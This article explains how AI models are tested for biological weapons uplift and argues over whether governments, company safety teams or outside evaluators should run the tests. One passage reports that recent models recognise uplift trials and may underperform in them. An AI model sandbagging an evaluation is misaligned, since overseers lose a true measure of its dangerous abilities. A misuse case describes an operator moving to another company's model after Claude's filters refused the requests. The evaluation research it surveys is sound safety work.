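# Who should test AI for biological weapons uplift: governments, company safety teams or outside evaluators

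## What biological uplift is and who tests for it

Biological uplift is how much more people can do with biology when they have an AI model than they could without one. In AI safety, the term nearly always means how much closer someone could come to making a biological weapon with a model's help than with the internet and whatever else they could already use. Leading AI developers now test their models for uplift before release, as do the British and American governments. A few outside organisations check the results or run their own tests. These evaluators use different methods and are accountable to different people, and whose findings should count is disputed.

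### A comparison, not a score

A model that knows a great deal of biology adds no uplift if its users could have done as well without it, for example by reading a textbook. A less knowledgeable model could matter more if it helped beginners notice their mistakes. To measure uplift, testers therefore have to compare how people perform with and without the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) defined uplift as better performance than people manage with internet resources alone. They barred participants in the internet-only group from using any language model, including the AI summaries above Google's search results.

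Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) records several conflicting uses. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, ties uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has rarely used the term, and when it has, it was comparing one version of a model with the next rather than comparing people.

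Uplift also depends on who gets the help. Zhang and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and some of theirs had studied English or philosophy. Developers usually mean someone more capable, with an undergraduate science degree or similar, so a trial on philosophy graduates may understate what such a person could do. Experts are trained biologists. They need less teaching, and a model helps them mostly by providing rarer skills they would otherwise need from colleagues.

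The other distinction is between known weapons, which someone has made or described before, and novel ones, which someone would first have to design. Developers tend to pair novices with known weapons and experts with novel ones. An expert who uses AI to make a known weapon faster fits neither pairing well.

### Four kinds of test

Evaluators rely on four kinds of test, and the cheapest are the furthest removed from what they want to know.

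A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score a model, often in comparison with human experts. Writing the questions and paying experts to answer them is expensive, but after that each run costs little more than the computing time. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI cites the faster pace of releases as a reason to use tests that scale, with occasional deeper checks. A benchmark doesn't measure how people use the model. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can cause errors in either direction, because people can get more out of a model by questioning it for hours than a single answer reveals, or get less by using it badly.

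In expert red-teaming, biologists question a model as an adversary might and judge how much its answers would help. They can follow up on a worrying answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. The method takes many hours of work from scarce specialists. It also has no comparison group working without the model, and the results depend so much on who asks the questions that two teams' verdicts are hard to compare.

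A planning trial compares a group given a model with a group given only the internet. Both groups plan an attack on paper and specialists grade the plans, but no one has to show that a plan would work in practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the planners are non-experts. Anthropic has also run uplift trials with experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) ranks these trials as the most relevant to risk among the company tests it compares, though they have no common standard. The groups are small because participants work for hours or days and graders are expensive. Zhang and colleagues note earlier uplift studies with only eight to ten people.

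In laboratory trials, people carry out biological procedures themselves. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, were asked to carry out a common, harmless procedure with bacteria. None had laboratory experience. Half could use ChatGPT and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The researchers say such trials measure "real uplift", because in their view untrained people more often lack skill than knowledge. These trials need equipment, constant supervision and an ethics review. They also take months to plan and run, and developers may well release a new model in the meantime. For safety, participants work on a harmless stand-in, so someone still has to judge how far success with it would carry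 over to a weapon.

All four also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may underperform in an uplift trial if they recognise it as one.

### How to read a small trial

In a hypothetical laboratory trial, 50 people have an AI model and 50 don't. Six people with AI complete the task, compared with four without it. The success rates are 12% and 8%, a ratio of 1.5. The headline "AI raises success by half" would be accurate, but the difference between the groups is only two people.

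A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. If a trial were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true ratio. The usual calculation for a ratio works on its logarithm, whose standard error here is √(1/6 − 1/50 + 1/4 − 1/50), or about 0.61. Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the logarithm of 1.5, then converting back, gives an interval from 0.45 to 5.0. That interval includes 1, which would mean AI made no difference, as well as a halving of the success rate and a fourfold increase. The result neither establishes uplift nor rules it out, and anyone who reports it as "no significant uplift" should add that the trial could easily have missed a large effect.

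Values below 1 are possible because a model can make people worse at a task. In early runs at Los Alamos, ChatGPT's instructions to volunteers included pressing a red button on machines that had no red button.

More participants narrow the interval. If 60 of 500 people succeeded with AI and 40 of 500 without, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the interval would run from 1.03 to 2.19 and just exclude 1. A trial would need close to 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Easy tasks also limit how much uplift a trial can show. If 45 of 50 people succeed without AI, the ratio cannot exceed 1.11 even when everyone with AI succeeds, which is why Romero-Severson and colleagues want tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish.

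Researchers disagree about what to do with trials that cannot be that large. Romero-Severson and colleagues would largely give up on statistical significance and instead record in detail where people get stuck and how the AI helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05. Even the thousand-person trial above would not meet that standard. The stricter level suits a scientific literature with a record of findings that other teams could not repeat, but it is less suited to release decisions, where missing a danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

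### Who runs the tests

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have safety teams that test each major model and publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report covering all its models. UK AISI has tested frontier models, the most capable of their day, since November 2023. Its American counterpart, a Commerce Department centre now called CAISSI, also works with private firms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry benchmark from one of them, the data company Scale AI.

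Third-party evaluators work outside both AI developers and governments. RAND has run planning trials. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, writes benchmarks and tests models for developers before release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio gained access to the OpenAI model on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

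### From a test result to a release decision

Developers use capability thresholds to decide how to act on test results. These are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which developers say they will add protections. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for biology and chemistry. The table draws on OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026); the labels CB-1 and CB-2 appear in Anthropic's system cards.

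| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them make | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Known weapons with catastrophic potential | Filter dangerous exchanges, vet users who need exemptions, tighten security |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-funded team without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need | Novel weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, advise policymakers on the worst threats |
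| High (OpenAI) | Novices with basic relevant training | Known threats | Put strong safeguards in place before release |
| Critical (OpenAI) | Experts, or nobody: the model does the full laboratory work itself through connected equipment | Novel threats, or in the automated case known ones under legal control | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Both companies fix the baseline in the past. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. If the baseline moved forward every year, danger could build up unnoticed, since each model might add only a little to the one before. But a trial's control group has to search today's internet, which has changed since 2021.

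None of these thresholds is a number. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. Other wordings come closer to a statistical test. One developer's threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), depends on "material uplift" to non-experts, and the *Threshold Exceedance Framework* takes "material" to mean both statistically significant and meaningfully large. By the arithmetic above, smaller trials are less likely to reach significance, so under this definition a developer that ran only small trials would seldom have to act on the results.

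In practice, the companies use judgement to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and held the second judgement "with some uncertainty". It released the Fable version to the public with biological safeguards and limited the more permissive Mythos version to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the model's successor. OpenAI groups the biology tests in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) by the threshold they help assess. It rated the model High but not Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

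### From voluntary commitments to the present

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, for risks that included biological ones. Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September, according to the history in Anthropic (2026), and the British government set up its institute in November. The US government then moved to make reporting compulsory. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that developers would have to hand over safety test results, but President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. The American testing centre, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI that year and later CAISSI. The companies' risk thresholds also began to affect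 releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, partly because of its own uplift trials, and in July OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. By November 2026 the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

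### Three views on who should test

People who favour government evaluators point out that states hold much of the knowledge about biological weapons and keep it secret. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the US government to rebuild its own expertise. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, wants clear triggers for action before a crisis and considers voluntary safeguards insufficient.

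The case for company safety teams rests on access and speed. They can test a model while it is still in training, with its safeguards off, and their employer can hold back a release without waiting for a law or a court.

Others prefer independent outside evaluators because they distrust both companies that grade their own products and agencies that answer to politicians. Anthropic partly shares this position. Its policy envisages third parties that decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. National regulators could fill this role, with auditors and standards bodies reviewing the arguments in the meantime. Few people want only one kind of evaluator. They disagree mainly about whose finding should prevail when a company wants to release a model and someone else has doubts.

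## The case for government evaluators

Much of what is known about why biological weapons programmes succeeded or failed is secret. Governments hold the records, and their intelligence agencies watch groups that might try to build such weapons. Supporters of government testing argue that an evaluator without this knowledge has to guess who might attack and what would help them. They add that a government has no model to sell, can test rival companies' models in the same way, and already answers to the public for national security.

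### What secret knowledge adds

Every uplift test assumes something about the attacker, and public evidence doesn't settle whether the people who would misuse a model are more like novices or trained biologists. Intelligence agencies know more about who is trying. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that he also said terrorists were already exploiting AI to improve their ability to attack, and that he announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre. Evaluators who can see the intelligence behind those warnings could design a test around the people MI5 worries about. Companies and academics can't check the warnings or build a test on them.

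Secret records are also useful for grading the results. Nobody carries out the plans in a planning trial, so the accuracy of a grade depends on how well the grader understands what would work. A biologist who has read only published work may give high marks to an approach that, according to secret records, a past programme tried without success. The grading notes are sensitive too, because a thorough explanation of why one plan beat another would help someone else write a plan. A government can classify the notes and still share them with other testers who have security clearance.

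Government evaluators can have access to classified information, which private testers can't get without a government's permission. Supporters also say that governments may lawfully handle dangerous material, but this advantage is limited. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permits work with dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, and American law lets universities and companies hold regulated pathogens if they register and accept inspections. Laboratory uplift trials can also use harmless stand-ins.

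Classified information should help most with known weapons, because people have made them before and left records. It should help less with novel weapons, where a leading specialist at a university or company may know more than anyone with a clearance. The case for government evaluators is therefore stronger for Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, than for CB-2. Outsiders can't easily judge how much classified information changes a test's result, because the evidence is also secret.

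### Two institutes and their remits

Britain moved first when its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute on October 26, 2023. A week later the technology secretary told a House of Lords committee that the institute would give the government's Frontier AI Taskforce a more permanent form. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described it as the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety for the public interest. The science and technology department (DSIT) presented *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to Parliament, with a ministerial foreword that called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Ministers felt that the technology had taken them by surprise, so they gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances (DSIT, *AI Safety Institute overview*, 2023).

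The institute has no enforcement powers. When it opened, the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* explained that the institute is not a regulator and does not make government policy. It took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025, and now describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and developing and testing ways to reduce them. In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the department also took over AI strategy and the task of getting the civil service to use more AI. The institute sells no model, but its parent department now has its own reasons to want AI to do well.

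The American institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency with more than 120 years of experience in measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and shifted its focus towards AI's commercial potential, though it kept the job of evaluating safety, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

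The centre kept biology in its remit after the change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current description of itself, lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the "demonstrable risks" it will focus on. The same page says CAISSI will compare American systems with those of adversaries, guard against foreign rules it considers burdensome for American technology, and help secure American dominance of international standards. The office that tests an American developer's model may therefore also argue for that developer's interests abroad.

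### How governments get models before release

Neither body can make a company hand over a model. Both rely on voluntary agreements.

The first American agreements came in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that each company's memorandum set up a framework for the institute to access that company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements also covered joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest ways the companies could make their models safer. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

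On May 5, 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit its instructions from Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the most detail on how the arrangement works. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. Staff from other parts of government may join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

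Britain's access began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where world leaders and the companies developing frontier AI agreed to collaborate on safety testing, according to the government announcement *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The government later signed broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that all of them include commitments to work with it, and it has a separate research partnership with Google DeepMind. The institute also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave its testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards for joint work with the American centre on finding weaknesses in them. Microsoft made agreements with the British and American governments in 2026.

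A company that dislikes a government's findings can decline to renew its testing agreement or delay sending its next model, but companies also have reasons to keep cooperating. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that combining government expertise with its own experience will help both sides anticipate national security risks and build public confidence in AI. A government with secret knowledge about weapons can also tell a developer things the developer could not find out alone.

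### Where the secret knowledge enters American tests

CAISI's remit is to lead "unclassified evaluations". In the United States, the argument that government evaluators can draw on secret knowledge therefore depends on how well the centre works with the agencies that hold it.

The main channel is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute formed in November 2024 and chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the departments of Defense (including the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence), Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Together they develop tests and benchmarks, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming,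 in fields including chemical and biological security.

The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories. NIST describes the members' contributions only broadly, as expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, but the Los Alamos trial described earlier is a more specific example. The laboratory had biologists who could design the task, benches where volunteers could attempt it, and supervisors to watch them. A national laboratory can have all of this on the same site as people cleared to read weapons intelligence. A software company would have to build or rent a laboratory, and it still wouldn't have access to that intelligence.

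A government can also order classified testing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the process assesses cyber capabilities and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Supporters want the same method used for biology. There, the company agreements permit classified testing, which is weaker than a process with named agencies and a deadline.

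### One scale for rival models

Each company tests its own models with its own methods, so a reader of two system cards can't easily tell which model is more dangerous. A government can give every model the same test. It can also test models whose makers have signed no agreement with it. The American centre has assessed several Chinese models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST's list of updates. Once such a model is released, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it, so knowing what it can do matters more. An American company could also test these models, but customers would have good reason to doubt its claims about a competitor.

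Two governments can also share the work. In July 2026, the American and British bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking, not biology, so it shows only that joint tests of a foreign model are possible.

No common scale for uplift exists yet. CAISSI has published draft guidance, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and is taking comments until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. If developers adopt the final version, their own trials would be easier to compare, and the government would have shaped tests it didn't run.

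Government evaluators are accountable to the public. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, expressed hope to the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could "enact policy in a way that best serves the American public". Ministers have to answer to Parliament, whereas a company's directors answer to investors. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its reports. The centre did not resume publication as a result, but its parent agency can't simply ignore Congress, which votes on its budget.

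### What supporters ask for

Supporters of government testing differ on how much of it they want. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the 2024 agreement by saying it was important that testing "happens at the national level", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. Neither Altman nor OpenAI asked the government to block a release in these statements.

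Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, including biosecurity researchers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued in *AI and biosecurity* (*Science*, 2024) that voluntary commitments are important but "cannot stand alone". They wanted national governments to pass laws and set mandatory rules to stop advanced biological models from contributing substantially to large-scale dangers such as new pandemic pathogens. They were writing about models trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins, rather than chatbots. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, because when testing is voluntary, a developer can decline the test most likely to go badly.

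Some members of Congress want to establish the American centre in law. A House Science Committee draft bill (2026), dated June 22, would require the commerce secretary to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days of the law taking effect. The existing centre has had three names, and the executive branch made each change. A centre established by law would be harder for a president or commerce secretary to reshape, though Congress could still underfund it.

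### Whether governments can keep up

Critics reply that governments are too slow and too poorly funded to do this work. Civil service pay is far below what AI companies offer the same researchers. Hiring takes months, security clearance can take longer, and a new model may arrive before evaluators finish their report on the previous one. This criticism fits the United States, whose centre runs on $10 million a year, has lost staff and has no permanent leader.

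Government testers have been faster than that suggests. By May 2026, 20 months after the first company agreements, the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month. Some were of unreleased models. Kimi K3 was released on July 16, and the preliminary report on it lists the weights as due by July 27, so the testers seem to have finished within eleven days. These figures don't show how thorough the tests were or how many concerned biology. Computers can score many hacking tasks automatically, whereas a planning trial needs participants and graders. No tester, public or private, can fit a laboratory trial into the few weeks before a release.

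Britain's experience suggests that the shortage of staff is partly a political choice. About eight months after starting as a taskforce, the AI Safety Institute had hired 23 technical researchers and recruited the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield as a research director. It aimed to have 50 to 60 researchers by the end of the year and had already begun testing models before their release. Pay did not stop it from hiring good people, although a few dozen researchers is a small team to cover biology, hacking and several other risks.

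Supporters say that contractors and secondees, staff on loan from other employers, can fill the remaining gap. Early on, when the AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers, it had partnered with 22 outside organisations to make "government-led evaluations" possible. The American centre uses Scale AI and has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. Contracting is also normal in American weapons science, which the government has controlled without employing most of the scientists. Universities, companies and non-profits run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories on the government's behalf.

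The reply works well for building benchmarks, recruiting trial participants and running laboratories. It works less well for tests that draw on classified knowledge of past weapons programmes, which is the main reason for having a government run them. A contractor without clearance knows no more about those programmes than a company's safety team does, and clearing the contractor brings back the delay. Secondees from other agencies are a better fit, since many already have clearance, and the American centre can borrow them through TRAINS. But their home agencies can call them back in a crisis, when testers would need them most.

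Contractors can have conflicts of interest too. Few organisations have expertise in both biology and frontier models, and some that do also work for developers. Meta, which makes its own models, bought 49% of the contractor Scale AI in 2025. A government needs enough experts of its own to notice when a contractor has set an easy test or read too much into a weak result, because hiring another contractor to check would raise the same problem.

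Money alone would not make governments independent of the companies either. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them in computing, credits for and access to their models, and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab's first tasks do not include testing for uplift. But Britain still needed the companies' models for advanced work in biology, even though it has national biosecurity centres and its own defence laboratory, and its evaluators need those models for every test they run.

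## The case for company safety teams

A developer's own safety team has a model from the beginning, while government evaluators have to wait for the company to send it. After release, only the company sees how people use the model.

### What early access allows

Training a frontier model takes months, and developers save copies along the way. A safety team can run biology benchmarks on those copies and see a dangerous ability developing long before release, which leaves time to build filters or plan a longer trial. Outside evaluators usually join near the end, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

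Some models may never reach outsiders. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An evaluator whose access starts shortly before a public launch would never see it. But access doesn't guarantee thorough testing, and Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), notes that the company's review before wide internal use is much shorter and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

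A company's own staff can test a model with the safeguards off whenever they like, to learn what someone who stole it could do with it. Governments need the developer to supply such a version. Anthropic concluded from its assessment of Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. An evaluator with access only to the public version would have had little chance of finding that out.

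The people who trained a model also know which instructions and tools bring out its best work. Evaluators who know less may get weak answers and wrongly report that the model is safe. Anthropic's policy used to set the effort spent on drawing out a model's abilities at 1% of computing power. In 2024 the company instead began requiring its testers to match the effort it expects from potential attackers. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company tried that hard, and a developer with a launch date has a reason to accept a low score.

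Once a safety team finds a problem, the company can retrain the model, tighten a filter or close an account without anyone's permission.

### From threat model to launch at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out how the company decides what to do with a model that raises concerns about biological risks. It took effect on July 8 and was the fifth version in less than five months.

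The process starts with threat models, specific accounts of who might cause a catastrophe and how. Anthropic must cover at least four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that sabotage the people relying on them, and the automation of research. For novel weapons, the attacker Anthropic has in mind is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities.

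Anthropic gave up its fixed list of tests in October 2024, arguing that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It said developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is under control. Staff gather evidence from their own evaluations and, where they think it appropriate, from outsiders. The company can drop a test that has become too easy, but outsiders can't know beforehand which result would stop a launch.

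Next, Anthropic's specialists draft a risk report. They weigh the model's abilities against its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify going ahead. Colleagues look for gaps in the argument, and trusted outsiders usually comment too.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the models it covers. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors. The company needs the board and the trust to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

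Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months but releases models more often. It publishes a system card for a model released between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must also publish an analysis of the new model.

The decision is subject to several checks. At least 200 employees can read the full risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must get an outside review of the conclusions only if it has cut important information from the public version and the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that crossed only the CB-2 threshold, for novel weapons, would not require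 one. The trust has been able to request a review since April 2026, but did not request one for the August report.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its main competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Both promises apply only to models past the AI research threshold, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

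In May 2026 Anthropic also rewrote its CB-2 threshold. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" attackers make novel weapons, while the new one requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it worries about.

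Thezvi considers models substituting for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. He expects developers to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. Anthropic partly fits the second prediction, since it gave Fable 5 stricter biological filters without declaring that the model had reached CB-2. An advantage of company testing is that a company can correct a badly worded threshold in weeks. But the chief executive who proposes the change also has products to sell, and only the board has to approve it, after consulting the trust.

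### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has explicit criteria for which dangers the company tracks. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and new since the 2021 baseline, and it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement all qualify.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees those leaders. The group sits between the testers and the chief executive, while Anthropic has one officer in that position, who shares the final decision. OpenAI's framework still includes a halt to development at Critical, but it also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable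 protections, provided that OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in September 2025, has a single threshold for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind also sets an alert level below the threshold, so that staff have time to plan a response before a model reaches it. To release a model that has reached the threshold, staff must present a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough, and one of the company's governance bodies must accept it.

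The early alarm leaves time for slow laboratory trials, but Anthropic's 2024 policy gives reason to be cautious about calculating such a margin precisely. The company once required a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level, but dropped the requirement because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

### Working together

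Companies can learn from one another's tests without waiting for a government to set a standard. They do this mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In May 2025 it published a paper on biosafety thresholds, and in July it published a classification of ways to prevent biological misuse.

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), experts from member companies and elsewhere consider a danger that tests of a chatbot alone could miss. AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks, could let a beginner use specialised biology software that normally takes years of training, or help an expert design something that neither the agent nor the software could produce alone. The Forum therefore wants evaluators to test agents and biology software together.

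Developers are well placed to do this for their own agents, and to watch for warning signs spread across many steps of a task. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers can't monitor biological software in general, and that no single organisation can manage the combined risk. Its brief offers members considerations rather than requirements, and contains no shared test or results for comparing their models.

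### What Anthropic saw its users doing

An evaluation can show that a model can help with a weapon, but not that anyone is trying to build one. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which includes five cases, drawn from its own users, of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic believed that no company had published such evidence before.

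The first began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the filter had already stopped the exchanges, Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. It closed the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and began using another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its results.

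In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on a potential pandemic virus. Anthropic's filters kept the work on two of its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude had provided mainly clerical help. In the third, a reseller's customer used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters let it through because the research aimed to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved toxins and venoms, and the filters barely interfered. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were scientists looking for new compounds, largely for medical purposes.

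Anthropic did not claim that any of the researchers meant harm. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying, "It's an incredibly nuanced situation." Knowing how to make a virus more dangerous can also help scientists recognise when a natural strain is becoming more dangerous, and a toxin can be a poison or the basis of a painkiller. People who announce a wish to kill are likely to be amateurs, since a careful attacker would describe the work as medicine. The researchers might not know the purpose of the work themselves. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

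Anthropic looked at the circumstances instead, such as links to a military institute, or a researcher's instruction that Claude keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports to a national programme. Hidden identities are weaker evidence, because anyone in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to conceal their location to use it, even for harmless work. The location rule also gave the company grounds to close accounts without deciding what their owners intended.

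These cases support the argument from usage data because a benchmark could not have shown that working scientists were using Claude for worrying research while the filters were aimed at novices. Anthropic concluded that filters alone couldn't separate good uses from bad ones, and that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it had vetted. But the company had picked its most notable cases. A novice whose first question was blocked by a filter would leave little to write about, so the five cases don't show that novices aren't trying.

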